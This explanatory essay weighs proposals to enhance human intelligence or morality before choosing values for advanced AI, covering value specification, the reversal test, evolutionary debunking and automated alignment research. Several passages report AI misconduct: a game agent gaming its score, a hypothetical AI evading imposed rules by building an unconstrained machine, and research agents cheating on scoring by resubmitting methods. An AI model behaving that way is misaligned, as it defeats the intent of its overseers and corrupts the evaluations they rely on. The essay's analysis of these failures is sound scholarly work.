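# Enhancing human cognition or moral reasoning in order to specify values for advanced AI: the proposals and the objections

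## Specifying values for an AI, and the two kinds of enhancement

Anyone who builds a very capable artificial intelligence (AI) system must decide what the system should aim for. Some writers argue that people as they are cannot do this safely, and that some people should first become more intelligent, wiser or morally better. Their argument, called the enhancement argument, has seven premises. The first is that an AI's values need to be chosen carefully, and the last is that enhanced people would have the authority to choose them.

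The question is pressing because researchers already design AI systems around particular values, often without defending the choice. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), an analysis of the research literature, found that studies often leave their moral concepts unspecified and rarely use any theory to justify their design choices. A poor choice also matters more as systems gain independence. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that a fixed set of aims can work well enough for a supervised tool but fail in an autonomous system that changes the world around it.

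### Choosing an aim and pursuing it

Value specification is deciding what an AI system should aim at, or what procedure should settle its aims, and technical alignment is making the system pursue them. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) borrows the legend of King Midas from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the legend shows how technical alignment can succeed while value specification fails. Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold. He got exactly what he asked for, but the wish was a bad one, so having it carried out more faithfully would not have helped him.

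The opposite failure is just as possible. Gabriel mentions chatbots that began to promote abusive content once the public could talk to them freely, though nobody had chosen abuse as the aim.

An AI agent rewarded for a high score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners circled endlessly to collect points and never finished the race. Its trainers knew they wanted it to finish, but the score they used as a stand-in for that goal did not capture it. The remedy is better engineering, so this case supports the argument for enhancement much less than examples of people like Midas, who want the wrong thing or have not thought through what they want.

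*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) likewise separates the problem of which values are appropriate for AI systems from the problem of implementing them. The two are easy to confuse because the phrase "AI alignment" covers both. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that the phrase's many meanings hide moral disagreements behind definitions that look technical.

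Gabriel doubts what he calls the "simple thesis", the idea that engineers could solve the technical problem now and load in whatever values people prefer later. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. This method suits moral theories that tell an agent to maximise something, such as act utilitarianism, which says the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. It suits rights less well, because a right forbids certain acts however much good they would do in total. If he is correct, enhanced people might take their time choosing values and then find that the available methods could not install them.

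*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) objects to dividing the problem into these two tasks. It argues that both concern an AI's objectives and so leave out the institutions around the AI, including which people count and how they keep negotiating the values. The objection counts against the view that the two tasks are the whole problem, but not against the distinction between having a bad aim and pursuing an aim badly.

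Within value specification, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) separates the moral question of what the target ought to be from the factual questions of what people want and what an action would lead to. It adds the difficulty that the target may change over time. Greater intelligence would plausibly help most with the factual questions. It is much less obvious that it would help as much with the moral one.

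### Writing the aims down

Direct specification means giving the AI a written list of aims or rules. The best-known example is the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. Danaher (2014), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)*, a commentary on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, argues that because people come to harm all the time, a powerful robot with a duty to prevent it might put everyone into an induced coma. Someone could redefine "harm" to rule out comas, but the drafters of human laws have never managed to foresee every case, and each new exception leaves other gaps open.

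In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) test whole moral theories in the same way. They imagine a "Golem Genie" that will return in fifty years and permanently enforce, throughout the universe, whatever consistent set of moral principles a person gives it. The genie can achieve its goals by methods nobody expects, and it follows the exact wording of a principle without using common sense to fill in the rest. They then replace the genie with a very powerful AI.

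If such an AI were told to maximise pleasure, it might fill its surroundings with tiny digital minds, each running a single blissful experience in a loop. Restricting the aim to human pleasure would not solve the problem. According to the neuroscience that Muehlhauser and Helm cite, pleasure is a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to a sensation, so the AI could use drugs or surgery to make people enjoy something easy to provide, like lying motionless on the ground. An AI told to minimise human suffering could do so by painlessly killing everyone.

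Satisfying people's desires is also a risky goal for an AI, although it seems safer because it appears to leave the choice with them. One person's desires are often inconsistent, and they conflict with other people's, so an optimiser could do better by rewiring everybody to want nothing except to lie quietly than by building a world that met the desires people have now. Fixed rules can also conflict, so that the AI must break one of them, and even a single rule against harming humans gives no guidance where every option, including doing nothing, harms someone. If the designers add rules as limits on an AI that has other goals, the rules are obstacles for it to get around, perhaps by building another machine that lacks them.

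Muehlhauser and Helm offer these cases as thought experiments and concede that they cannot show that every moral theory would end this badly. They assume an AI that pursues an explicit goal to the limit, and they set aside the reinforcement learners of their day. A system that had learned the ordinary sense of "harm" from human examples might avoid the genie's mistakes, but they reply that it could make others, by generalising from a coincidence in the examples or by creating situations that no example covered. The cases are stronger evidence that the rules themselves are incomplete. Nearly everyone immediately rejects painless extinction, so "minimise suffering" cannot state everything they care about.

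Specifying an AI's values directly requires human judgement at every stage. Somebody has to choose the list of values, work out its consequences, and rank the values for cases where they conflict.

### Leaving the aims to a procedure

Indirect specification gives the AI a procedure for determining its aims. Bostrom calls this indirect normativity. *Indirect normativity*, a short reference entry by Pablo, gives the example of an AI whose values are those a rational agent would have under idealised conditions. The approach is attractive because the AI takes over the hard intellectual work, according to *Superintelligence 14*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book. Muehlhauser and Helm favour a version based on extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had reflected longer.

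In other versions, the AI would learn from people as they are. Gabriel considers an AI that copies a moral expert, one that infers values from the behaviour of large numbers of people, and a process that breeds agents in a simulated society and keeps those that seem most moral. Each raises the original question again, because someone must decide who the expert is, whether the data should include the conduct of sociopaths, or by what standard one agent is more moral than another. Studying what people do cannot answer these questions, because people may act wrongly.

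Muehlhauser and Helm raise similar questions about their own proposal, asking which method of extrapolation to use, whose values to feed into it, and whether the results would agree. Danaher adds that a slight error in the procedure could be devastating if the machine had a decisive advantage over everyone else.

An AI that learns from people also has to cope with how poorly they know their own preferences. In a 2005 experiment that Muehlhauser and Helm describe, researchers showed men two photographs of women's faces, asked which was more attractive, then handed over the chosen picture and asked the men to explain their choice. Sometimes the researchers used sleight of hand to give them the rejected picture instead. Very few of the men noticed, and those who missed the switch readily gave reasons for a choice they had not made. A man who had picked a solemn face, for example, might praise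 the other woman's smile. The result is only a warning, because a snap judgement about a photograph is very different from a considered moral conviction.

Bostrom's book also describes augmentation, which is easily confused with the enhancement argument. Augmentation starts with a being that has good motives, such as a decent human, and raises its intelligence until it becomes the superintelligence. Under the more modest enhancement argument, enhanced people would choose the values, or the procedure, and a separate AI would act on them.

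### What counts as enhancement

Cognitive enhancement is an intervention that raises a healthy person's ability to learn, remember, reason or solve problems. Strong cognitive enhancement is a gain of roughly 30 to 50 IQ points, enough to take an average person to genius level. Its advocates call it human intelligence amplification. Moral enhancement is an intervention meant to improve a person's moral motives, judgement or conduct.

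Some philosophers define moral enhancement more narrowly. Douglas (2008), in *Moral Enhancement*, defines it in terms of motives alone. He says a person morally enhances herself if she changes herself in a way that can reasonably be expected to give her better motives, taken together, than she would otherwise have had. The definition allows one motive to get worse if the whole set improves, and it allows any means, including pills and self-examination.

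In their encyclopaedia entry *Moral enhancement*, Forsberg and Douglas classify the possibilities by target (the trait to change, such as empathy), metric (the kind of improvement sought, such as more frequent good deeds) and means. *Amoral enhancement* (2017) notes that it is hard to define what would count as a moral enhancement, but not what would count as a cognitive one. Most people agree on what a better memory is, but calling one motive better than another requires a position on what is morally better.

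Medical treatment differs from both kinds of enhancement because it restores function to someone who is ill or impaired. The same pill can be treatment for one person and enhancement for another. In *Smart Policy*, Bostrom and Roache (2009) expect the boundary to blur further as medicine takes on aims like preserving full mental ability into old age.

Education is harder to separate from enhancement. Bostrom and Roache treat it as the prime example of cognitive enhancement, and they also count the World Wide Web and even peer-reviewed journals. This broad definition is reasonable in that, by their account, such means had done far more for people's effective abilities than any drug. But it would make the argument for enhancement almost empty, because hardly anyone denies that the people who choose an AI's values should be well educated. The dispute is over drugs, implants and genetic changes,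 which act on the brain directly, whereas a teacher works through the pupil's own understanding and the pupil can argue back. Education is therefore best distinguished from these methods by how it works, even where its effects are the same.

AI tools also need separate treatment, although PhilPapers, an index of philosophical research, lists AI among the techniques of moral enhancement. An artificial moral adviser, an AI system that helps someone reason about moral questions, may improve a decision without changing the person's own abilities or motives. Unlike a drug, it also has built-in values that somebody has already chosen.

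### Coffee, a drug against aggression, and a course in logic

Coffee is a small, temporary cognitive enhancement because it makes a healthy drinker more alert, and alert people learn and reason better than drowsy ones. Ordinarily it has nothing to do with morals. But if a judge drinks a cup to help her give the last defendant of the day a fair hearing, a definition based on purpose would also count her coffee as a moral enhancement, so the definition is loose in borderline cases like this one.

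A drug that reduces aggression is close to Douglas's leading example. It is treatment when given to a patient whose violence comes from a disorder, but moral enhancement when given to a healthy man who flares up at mild provocation, because it weakens a bad motive and may also make room for sympathy and for reasoning that anger would have clouded. But Douglas notes that when one person attacks another in the street, impulsive aggression may be what a bystander needs. A timid bystander who took the drug might end up with worse motives than before. Even if whoever gave it to him meant to improve him morally, it would count as a moral enhancement on Douglas's definition only if it was reasonable to expect improvement.

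A course in logic uses the means of education, but it has the effect of a cognitive enhancement if students then reason better about matters outside the syllabus. It may also have a moral effect. Forsberg and Douglas report a proposal to count logical competence among "procedural" moral enhancements, which improve how a person reaches moral judgements without dictating the judgements. But better reasoning improves conduct only in someone who already cares at least a little about acting well. A swindler could use the same course to make frauds more convincing.

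### Two literatures

The bioethical debate about moral enhancement took shape in 2008, when Douglas answered opponents of biomedical enhancement who feared that enhanced people would gain at everyone else's expense. He pointed out that better motives generally work to other people's advantage. In the same year, Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued, as Gordon and Ragonese summarise it in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, that a morally corrupt minority could abuse cognitive enhancement, so humankind urgently needs to pursue moral enhancement first. In a later paper, Persson traces the problem to a common-sense morality that evolved in small societies with primitive technology. He argues that a morality revised for a world in which technology affects distant people for centuries would be much more demanding for everyone, and that people would need stronger moral motivation to live up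 to it.

During the 2000s, Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and other writers on AI risk asked what goals to give a machine that might escape human control. Muehlhauser and Helm built on that work and recommended a better procedure for the machine, with no change to the people who design it. Advocates of enhancement take up the problem these writers raised but draw their remedy from bioethics. Those who favor strong cognitive enhancement would begin with intelligence, whereas the bioethicists Persson and Savulescu wanted moral improvement first.

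## The argument for making people more intelligent first

Putting intelligence first takes more than the belief that clever people make better decisions. Written out in full, the enhancement argument has seven premises:

1. Need: AI systems will act on aims that people settle, and some errors in those aims may be irreversible.
2. Shortfall: people as they are cannot settle those aims, or check them, well enough.
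3. Efficacy: enhancement would improve the abilities that this work calls for.
4. Fidelity: enhancement would preserve the values that matter.
5. Safety: enhancing people would reduce the danger on balance.
6. Permissibility: there is an ethical way to do it.
7. Authority: the enhanced people may decide for everyone else.

If all seven hold, some people should undergo enhancement before anyone specifies the values of a very capable AI.

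This list is a reconstruction, because advocates defend some of the steps at length and pass quickly over others. Somebody who gave each of the seven premises an 80 per cent chance of being true, and treated them as independent, would give the whole argument only about a 21 per cent chance. The real figure could be higher because the premises are not really independent. For example, a method that clearly improved people's judgement would probably also be safer. Even a plan with poor odds may deserve effort if every other plan has worse ones.

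A parallel argument is that present people cannot solve technical alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the aims they give it. This argument depends less on who has the authority to choose those aims, because engineers who could make a system pursue any aim could leave the choice to somebody else.

### Whether mistakes would be permanent

Engineers usually learn from failure because they survive it. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification (HIA), argues in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) that developers who got a sufficiently powerful AI system wrong on their first attempt would have no second one, so they would need to rely on foresight instead of trial and error. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about alignment research, where an over-optimistic assessment of a system's safety could lead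 a developer to release it before anybody catches the mistake.

Both arguments concern systems powerful enough to escape correction. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, observe that there may be nothing wrong with a personal assistant that follows its owner's preferences, if it can significantly affect only the owner. A system that could shape humanity's whole future should not depend on one person's whims. The need premise therefore holds only for some systems, and it is weaker the more developers can revise a system's aims after release. If they can revise those aims, people only have to choose a tolerable starting point, which is much easier than getting the values right once and for all.

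### How the proposal developed

Eliezer Yudkowsky is now one of the best-known advocates of enhancement, but he once doubted it. In an essay on AI and global risk from the 2000s, he warned against assuming that augmenting humans would be easier or safer than building "Friendly AI", his name for an AI whose goals are good for people. He compared augmenting humans to inflating a bird to the size of an airliner, and building AI to building the airliner. If AI is easier, somebody else will build it while people wait for enhancement, and the wait could be fatal. He did not claim much confidence in this, and wrote that he might switch jobs if he learned of an enhancement technique that was easier and safer than AI and also powerful enough to matter.

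In 2011 Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currency, argued for the opposite order. He reasoned that people below some level of intelligence must have almost no chance of building a Friendly AI. Humans seemed to him at best barely intelligent enough to build a dangerous superintelligence, and it would be a surprising coincidence if that were also enough to build a safe one. He thought the risk of building a dangerous AI by accident rises and then falls as the builders' intelligence increases, presumably because less intelligent builders cannot build anything dangerous and highly intelligent ones know how to avoid it. He proposed investing in cloning or embryo selection to produce more people as intelligent as the mathematician John von Neumann, and trying to delay serious AI work until they had grown up. If that effort ended in disaster, he thought, human values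 would at least be more likely to keep some influence on the future.

Some of the objections Dai met at the time still apply. One reader pointed out that what people can build depends on accumulated knowledge as well as intelligence, since people with much the same brains built both windmills and space shuttles. Another asked for evidence that the gap in difficulty between building a safe AI and building a dangerous one would be much smaller for someone like John von Neumann than for an ordinary clever researcher. Dai answered that such people, if they were no less rational than the rest of us, would at least notice that the task was beyond them and look for a less direct approach. But that assumes brilliant people judge their own limits accurately.

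In 2013, Luke Muehlhauser weighed five considerations about whether making people more intelligent would make AI safer. A Friendly AI might need a large team of people with IQs above 200, while people with IQs between 130 and 170 could build a dangerous one with more computing power and a few more decades of trial and error. Safety researchers might keep an enhancement technique to themselves and gain an advantage over everyone else. Enhancement might make people more rational and better at philosophy, so that more of them recognised the danger. It might make AI development depend more on the designers' understanding and less on hardware. It would also probably spread widely and speed up science and the economy, which could help or harm safety. He thought this last effect mattered most, and reluctantly leaned towards thinking that faster growth was bad for safety.

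He doubted that the problem needed anyone with an IQ of 200. He thought people with IQs of 130 to 170 could probably solve it in 50 to 150 years if they worked on the right questions and nobody was racing them to build something worse. If they failed, he would blame a lack of rationality and philosophical skill, and he was not confident that those improve with IQ beyond about 140. These figures were guesses in a quick sketch. But if he was right that rationality and philosophical skill are the scarce abilities, the efficacy premise is doubtful even if some drug or genetic change works as its makers promise, because it would raise the wrong ability.

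By 2025 Yudkowsky had changed his mind about whether to enhance humans before building advanced AI. That year he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's website, in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they call enhancement the most promising option they know of. They have in mind researchers one or two steps beyond Einstein or von Neumann. They say it is very uncertain whether the plan would work, and they want other options explored too.

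They argue much more firmly that AI development must stop first. Enhanced researchers would need years or decades and could not finish before companies that build AI by present methods, so those companies have to close. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who surveys possible strategies in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, understands the leadership of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, to favour a global pause followed by enhanced human labour as well.

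A halt to AI development answers Yudkowsky's old worry, because it would leave time to enhance people even if building AI is easier. But it adds a large political condition that is not among the seven premises. It also weakens the case for the shortfall premise, since a long halt would give ordinary researchers the time that Muehlhauser thought they needed. Enhancement would then be necessary only if time and better methods could not make up for a lack of intelligence.

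### Dai's plan, and who is arguing about values

Dai has since proposed a plan that bears more directly on values. It begins by pausing AI development and genetically enhancing human intelligence. The enhanced people would then work on metaphilosophy (the study of what philosophical questions are and how to answer them) and other parts of AI safety. Once they understood how to tell good philosophical reasoning from bad, they could hand the remaining questions to a superintelligent AI or decide for themselves what to do next. Dai says he has wanted for decades to get answers to philosophical problems from such a system, and that the difficulty is making sure the answers are correct.

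In this form of indirect specification, the enhanced people would certify a method for finding out which values are right, and the AI would apply it. They would still be making a major decision for everyone else, because a method that gave weight to intuitions about fairness could select quite different values from one that dismissed those intuitions.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue mainly about technical alignment. They want enhanced researchers to work out how to build an aligned and stable superintelligence, and they treat ordinary human motives as good enough to guide the work. Muehlhauser and, in 2011, Dai were also chiefly asking who could build a safe system, though Muehlhauser counted indirect normativity, a way of choosing values, among the technical problems. Evidence that enhancement would help with technical alignment does not necessarily show that it would help people choose values,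 because a researcher who never fools herself about a proof may have no special insight into how much liberty is worth giving up for welfare.

Some people object that the world lacks wisdom and good values more than it lacks IQ. Benson-Tilsen replies that judgement and wisdom are difficult cognitive tasks, and that even values depend on understanding. The claim about values is plausible when they rest on facts. For example, people who learn that an animal feels pain often change their view of how to treat it. The claim is less plausible when two people agree on the facts and still care about different things.

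### Telling a real solution from an apparent one

Yudkowsky and Soares support the shortfall premise mainly with a claim about self-deception. They argue that people who work on alignment have not reached the level where believing they have a solution is good evidence that they have one. They compare this to alchemy. Someone who knows how to turn lead into gold, which nuclear physics makes possible, should be in a noticeably different state of mind from someone who merely feels enlightened about it, but the alchemists could not tell the difference and reliably fooled themselves. Scientists still cling to pet theories, which usually does little harm because a wrong theory rarely kills everybody. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that enhanced researchers would still make mistakes, but would notice when they were rationalising and would no longer be systematically overconfident.

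The history of alchemy fits poorly with the argument for making people more intelligent first. Isaac Newton, one of the most gifted thinkers on record, spent years on alchemical experiments. The physicists who later transmuted one element into another had better instruments and two more centuries of other people's results, and there is no reason to think they were cleverer than Newton. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that those results came from repeated failure, which AI may not permit. They point to Einstein, who worked out general relativity from slight evidence by thinking hard. His success shows that this is possible, but not how often thinkers of his ability are just as sure and turn out to be wrong. Einstein spent his last decades on a unified field theory that never succeeded.

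There is better support for the claim that human judgement is inadequate for alignment research than for the proposal to fix this by making people more intelligent. Bowkis and colleagues, at the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, single out "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Their historical example is the aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists supposed light waves must travel through. Most physicists accepted it without good evidence until Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced them to give it up. Physics recovered because its hypotheses are easy to test. Such correction works less well in psychology, where testing is harder, and alignment researchers lack safe ways to find out that they have gone wrong.

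Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported a recent failure of this kind in its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its systems. Its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company has since added tests for these behaviours, but it says the most worrying behaviours remain difficult to find before release.

Even if the diagnosis is right, enhancement is only one possible response. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues describe five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI. People's judgements are biased and shift with context, their values conflict, their attention is limited, they reason poorly about what would have happened otherwise, and they cannot verify work beyond their expertise. They recommend research in the cognitive and social sciences on how to strengthen the human judgements that training depends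 on. A supervisor who runs out of attention may need colleagues and better tools more than a higher IQ. A higher IQ might help her check difficult work, but it is hard to see how it would settle a conflict of values.

Values raise a further problem because nobody has a test for a moral conclusion comparable to the tests an alchemist can run on his metal. Enhanced people therefore could not confirm by experiment that they had chosen well, and neither could anyone else.

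### Human motives as a starting point

Yudkowsky and Soares describe humans as "pre-aligned". They mean that the cleverest people have the same basic prosocial motives as everybody else, and that a modestly enhanced person would keep the brain architecture and emotions that produce those motives. An AI might have very different motives, even if it has learned to sound human. Carlsmith likewise assumes that enhanced humans would inherit human motivations by default. The claim is limited to modest gains, so it doesn't require anyone to remain sane while growing into a mind millions of times larger.

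They also say that the people chosen should be visibly altruistic to begin with, become more intelligent slowly, and work in an institution with well-designed incentives, because a group in charge of creating superintelligence might try to seize power. These precautions are sensible, but needing them implies that being human is not enough to make someone trustworthy, and an ambitious person can fake altruism.

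Ordinary decency might be enough for a technical project, but someone choosing values for an AI has to ask whether ordinary human values are any good. Dale and Saad give an evolutionary reason for doubt, which they introduce with an analogy. Suppose a woman believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that someone once gave her a pill designed to make her believe it. Her belief might still be true, but she has lost her reason for holding it, because the pill would have worked whether or not the belief was true.

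An evolutionary debunking argument applies the same reasoning to moral beliefs. Its premises are that natural selection shaped people's values and that selection favours whatever helps an organism reproduce, whether or not it matches any moral truth. Its conclusion is that those values lack justification. Global versions cover all moral beliefs, while local versions cover only particular ones, such as the belief that retribution is good in itself or that one's own species matters most.

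The global version would defeat the enhancement argument along with most other proposals. If people cannot make a reasonable guess at the right values, enhanced people could not either, because they would reason from the same evolved starting point. The local version, in which some inherited values are suspect and others are sound, is much more favorable to the argument. Careful thinkers might use the sound values to correct the rest, and better reasoning would plausibly help them do it. Advocates therefore have to hold that human values need correction but are sound enough to guide it. They also have to use "pre-aligned" to mean only that people have a decent starting point. If human values needed no correction, the enhanced people would have only engineering left to do.

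Dale and Saad acknowledge that these arguments are extremely controversial, and that some philosophers reject them because the same reasoning would undermine beliefs far outside morality. They reply that even an argument of doubtful soundness can reasonably lower a person's confidence in a moral view. They also argue that humanity's moral record suggests an AI aligned with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. They propose a parliamentary approach, which responds to doubt about human values by having several moral views share influence over the AI's values, and does not require changing anyone's brain.

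### The reversal test

Many people feel that raising human intelligence would turn out badly. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) offers a way to test whether this feeling is only attachment to the way things are. Such attachment is common. In one study the paper cites, Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers who already had a very reliable supply, 60.2 per cent chose to keep it and 5.7 per cent preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that another group had. In that other group, 58.3 per cent chose to keep their service and 5.8 per cent preferred the more reliable one.

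When a critic says that a small increase in human intelligence would be worse for society overall, Bostrom and Ord's test is to ask whether a small decrease would be better. Hardly anyone thinks it would, so the critic is left believing that the present level is a local maximum, meaning that a small change in either direction would make things worse. A curve relating intelligence to its consequences for society has few such points, and it would be a striking coincidence if humanity happened to be at one. The critic therefore needs to explain why it is, and a critic who cannot is probably influenced by status quo bias.

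Sometimes there is a good explanation for why a trait is already near its best value. Natural selection, for example, has probably brought the human heart close to the best size for a human body. Bostrom and Ord deny that the same holds for intelligence. Literacy and long concentration on abstract material brought no advantage on the savanna, and a large brain used energy that was then scarce and made birth more dangerous than it is with modern obstetrics. Selection also favours traits that help people reproduce, whether or not those traits make their lives better.

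A more serious reply is that society has adapted to people's present intelligence. Schools, tax codes and games all suit people of roughly that level, so it would be no coincidence if it worked better than one slightly higher or lower. Bostrom and Ord treat this as a problem of transition, like the United States switching to the metric system, and answer that the disruption would happen only once while the benefits would be permanent.

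"The Reversal Test" (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) adds a thought experiment, the double reversal test, to show that the difficulties of the transition do not explain opposition to enhancement. A chemical gets into the water supply and will cause mild brain damage that nobody can prevent. Scientists offer a gene therapy that raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the loss, and almost everyone would accept it. Years later the chemical begins to disappear, and people will gradually become more intelligent than they ever were. It would be absurd to poison the water to stop this. But a person willing to let the rise happen then has little reason to refuse the same rise today.

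The story is persuasive about a slow, general and modest rise, but the enhancement argument requires a much larger one, of two to three standard deviations in IQ, perhaps in a small group. Bostrom and Ord note that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide interval is more likely than a narrow one to contain a peak. One-off disruption is also a small matter only if nothing irreversible happens during it. If enhanced people were settling an AI's values at the time, its effects could last. Clarke (2016) also argues that opponents of a change can meet the burden of proof in a way that Bostrom and Ord fail to recognise, and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they suppose.

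Benson-Tilsen applies the test to the danger from AI. He says that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk of extinction, and he finds it implausible that the present level of intelligence is the best one for avoiding it. He infers that raising intelligence would probably reduce the risk, but adds that this is not really a proof.

His first answer is the weak point. The test works only against people who reject a change in both directions, and someone might sincerely believe that a less intelligent humanity would be safer because it would take longer to build AI. Dai's inverted U implies this if humans are only just clever enough to build a dangerous system, because risk would still be rising with intelligence. A small gain in intelligence would then increase the risk, and only a gain large enough to pass the peak would reduce it. Benson-Tilsen's later *HIA and X-risk part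 2* collects the reasons why enhancement might raise the risk.

### Leaving the work to AI systems

The main alternative to enhancing people is to have AI systems do the difficult research. Carlsmith lists automated alignment researchers and enhanced human labour as possible intermediate goals, and he wants people to try extremely hard to use future AI labour for safety. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea, arguing that an AI able to solve a problem that the best human researchers can't solve would already be clever enough to be dangerous. They also argue that nobody has correct answers to train it on or could check whether its proposals were safe.

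*Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, April 2026) explored whether weak models could supervise the training of stronger ones. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) reported a larger test in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. AI agents tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in other AI models, including deception, flattering users by agreeing with their false beliefs, and revealing private information. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and most of the models they worked on were small. Five agents worked on each failure at once. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and received a score. It repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours.

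The score came from three to five benchmarks, which are standard tests with fixed scoring rules. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated the fraction of the available improvement that a method achieved:

(score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

They combined the fractions with a geometric mean, which gives uneven results a lower score than an ordinary average would. A method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on one benchmark and 10 per cent on another would score 30 per cent instead of 50. They also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and they kept one benchmark hidden from the agents to see whether the improvement carried over to it.

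Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure, and that the leading methods also beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 researchers who had each worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had up to eight hours to devise a method. The researchers covered seven of the failures, and the best AI method beat the best human one on all seven. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average, against 20 per cent for the human proposals. The agents did no better when they started from a human idea than when they chose their own.

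The comparison is biased in the agents' favour, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans submitted a single idea and could not revise it, while each AI result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. In another trial, a weaker Claude model worked for about 60 hours on an early version of a stronger one and closed 65 per cent of the safety gap. The released version of the stronger model, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72 per cent.

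These results count against a broad claim that AI cannot usefully work on alignment, but they do not refute Yudkowsky and Soares, who are concerned with problems that nobody can yet measure. Bowkis and colleagues explain why success on benchmarks might not extend to these problems. When people cannot reliably judge the work, training an AI on their approval shifts its errors toward those that reviewers are least likely to catch. The AI may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for. For instance, an AI designing a test for deceptive behaviour might give the file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested. And because copies of one model share the same training, a thousand AI-written studies may all repeat the same mistake.

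AI could also help develop enhancement technologies. Carlsmith mentions a narrow "scientist AI" that would speed up the development of technologies for enhancing human labour, and Yudkowsky and Soares think AI built for biotechnology might do some of this work.

The August study did not test anyone's ability to choose values. Chen and colleagues picked the ten failures, and the benchmarks already reflected somebody's view of good behaviour. For example, a privacy violation meant revealing or acting on personal information when the model should not, and people had decided which cases those were. An earlier version of the report, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, described the judge of each method as "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human". The later version refers to pre-specified benchmarks in place of open-ended human judgement, which is more accurate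 because fallible humans had specified the benchmarks.

Anthropic notes that the study did not measure political bias, for which people would disagree about what a perfect score is. They would also disagree about the perfect score on a benchmark for how to weigh honesty against kindness, or the interests of people alive now against those of later generations. An automated researcher could raise a model's score on any such benchmark only after somebody had written it.

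## How much cognitive enhancement can achieve, and how soon

If people must decide what an AI should aim for, the case for enhancing them depends on a method that makes them better at deciding. Advocates of enhancement want a gain of 30 to 50 IQ points, or two to three standard deviations. No method available today comes close, and the most promising ones would take decades. IQ is only a stand-in for the judgement needed to choose values, but *HIA and X-risk part 2* supports using it on practical grounds, because a trait that is hard to measure is also hard to increase.

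### Drugs

Drugs are the easiest method to test, because they act within hours and researchers can compare them with a placebo. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) combined 47 studies of healthy adults who were not short of sleep. Participants took modafinil (a treatment for narcolepsy), methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin) or dextroamphetamine, and did cognitive tests while the drug was active. Modafinil raised performance by 0.12 standard deviations on average and methylphenidate by 0.21, while dextroamphetamine had no detectable effect. On an IQ test, effects of that size would equal about two and three points, although these studies used narrower tests of memory, attention and self-control.

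Some abilities improved more than others. Methylphenidate improved recall by 0.43 standard deviations and sustained attention by 0.42, which might help someone get through a long document. But Roberts and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not support users' belief that these drugs are effective enhancers.

Short tests of memory and attention may not show how a drug affects people who have to plan. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, therefore gave 40 people aged 18 to 35 the knapsack problem. Given a set of items, each with a weight and a value, participants have to pick the most valuable combination that stays under a weight limit. The obvious approach of starting with the items that offer the most value for their weight often leaves spare capacity that a different combination would have used.

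Each participant attended four sessions, at least a week apart, and took one of the three drugs or a placebo at each without knowing which. At every session they tried eight versions of the problem twice. The drugs made them work harder. On methylphenidate they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as on the hardest ones after a placebo, and they moved items in or out of the bag about six more times. But they found the best answer no more often on the drugs than after a placebo, and the bags they submitted were worth very slightly less. Each move also achieved less, as though the problem had become 1.5 points harder on a difficulty scale from 0 to 4.

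People whose moves were more productive than average on the placebo tended to fall below average on each drug, while those who had been below average tended to rise above it. Bowman and colleagues attribute this to a less systematic approach, because the first full bag that participants tried was more random on the drugs. If the same thing happens with other difficult problems, stimulants would be a poor choice for the talented people whom advocates most want to enhance. Whether it does is very uncertain, because the experiment tested only single doses in 40 young adults.

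Sambeth, Toth and Blokland (2025) ran a more realistic test, described in *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting*. They gave 75 students four short texts to study and an exam on them the next day. Students who took methylphenidate before studying had an average grade of 6.6 out of 10, those who took it before the exam had 7.0, and those who took only placebos had 6.4. These differences could easily be due to chance. But groups of about 25 are much too small to reveal an effect as modest as the one Roberts and colleagues found, so the trial is evidence only against a large benefit.

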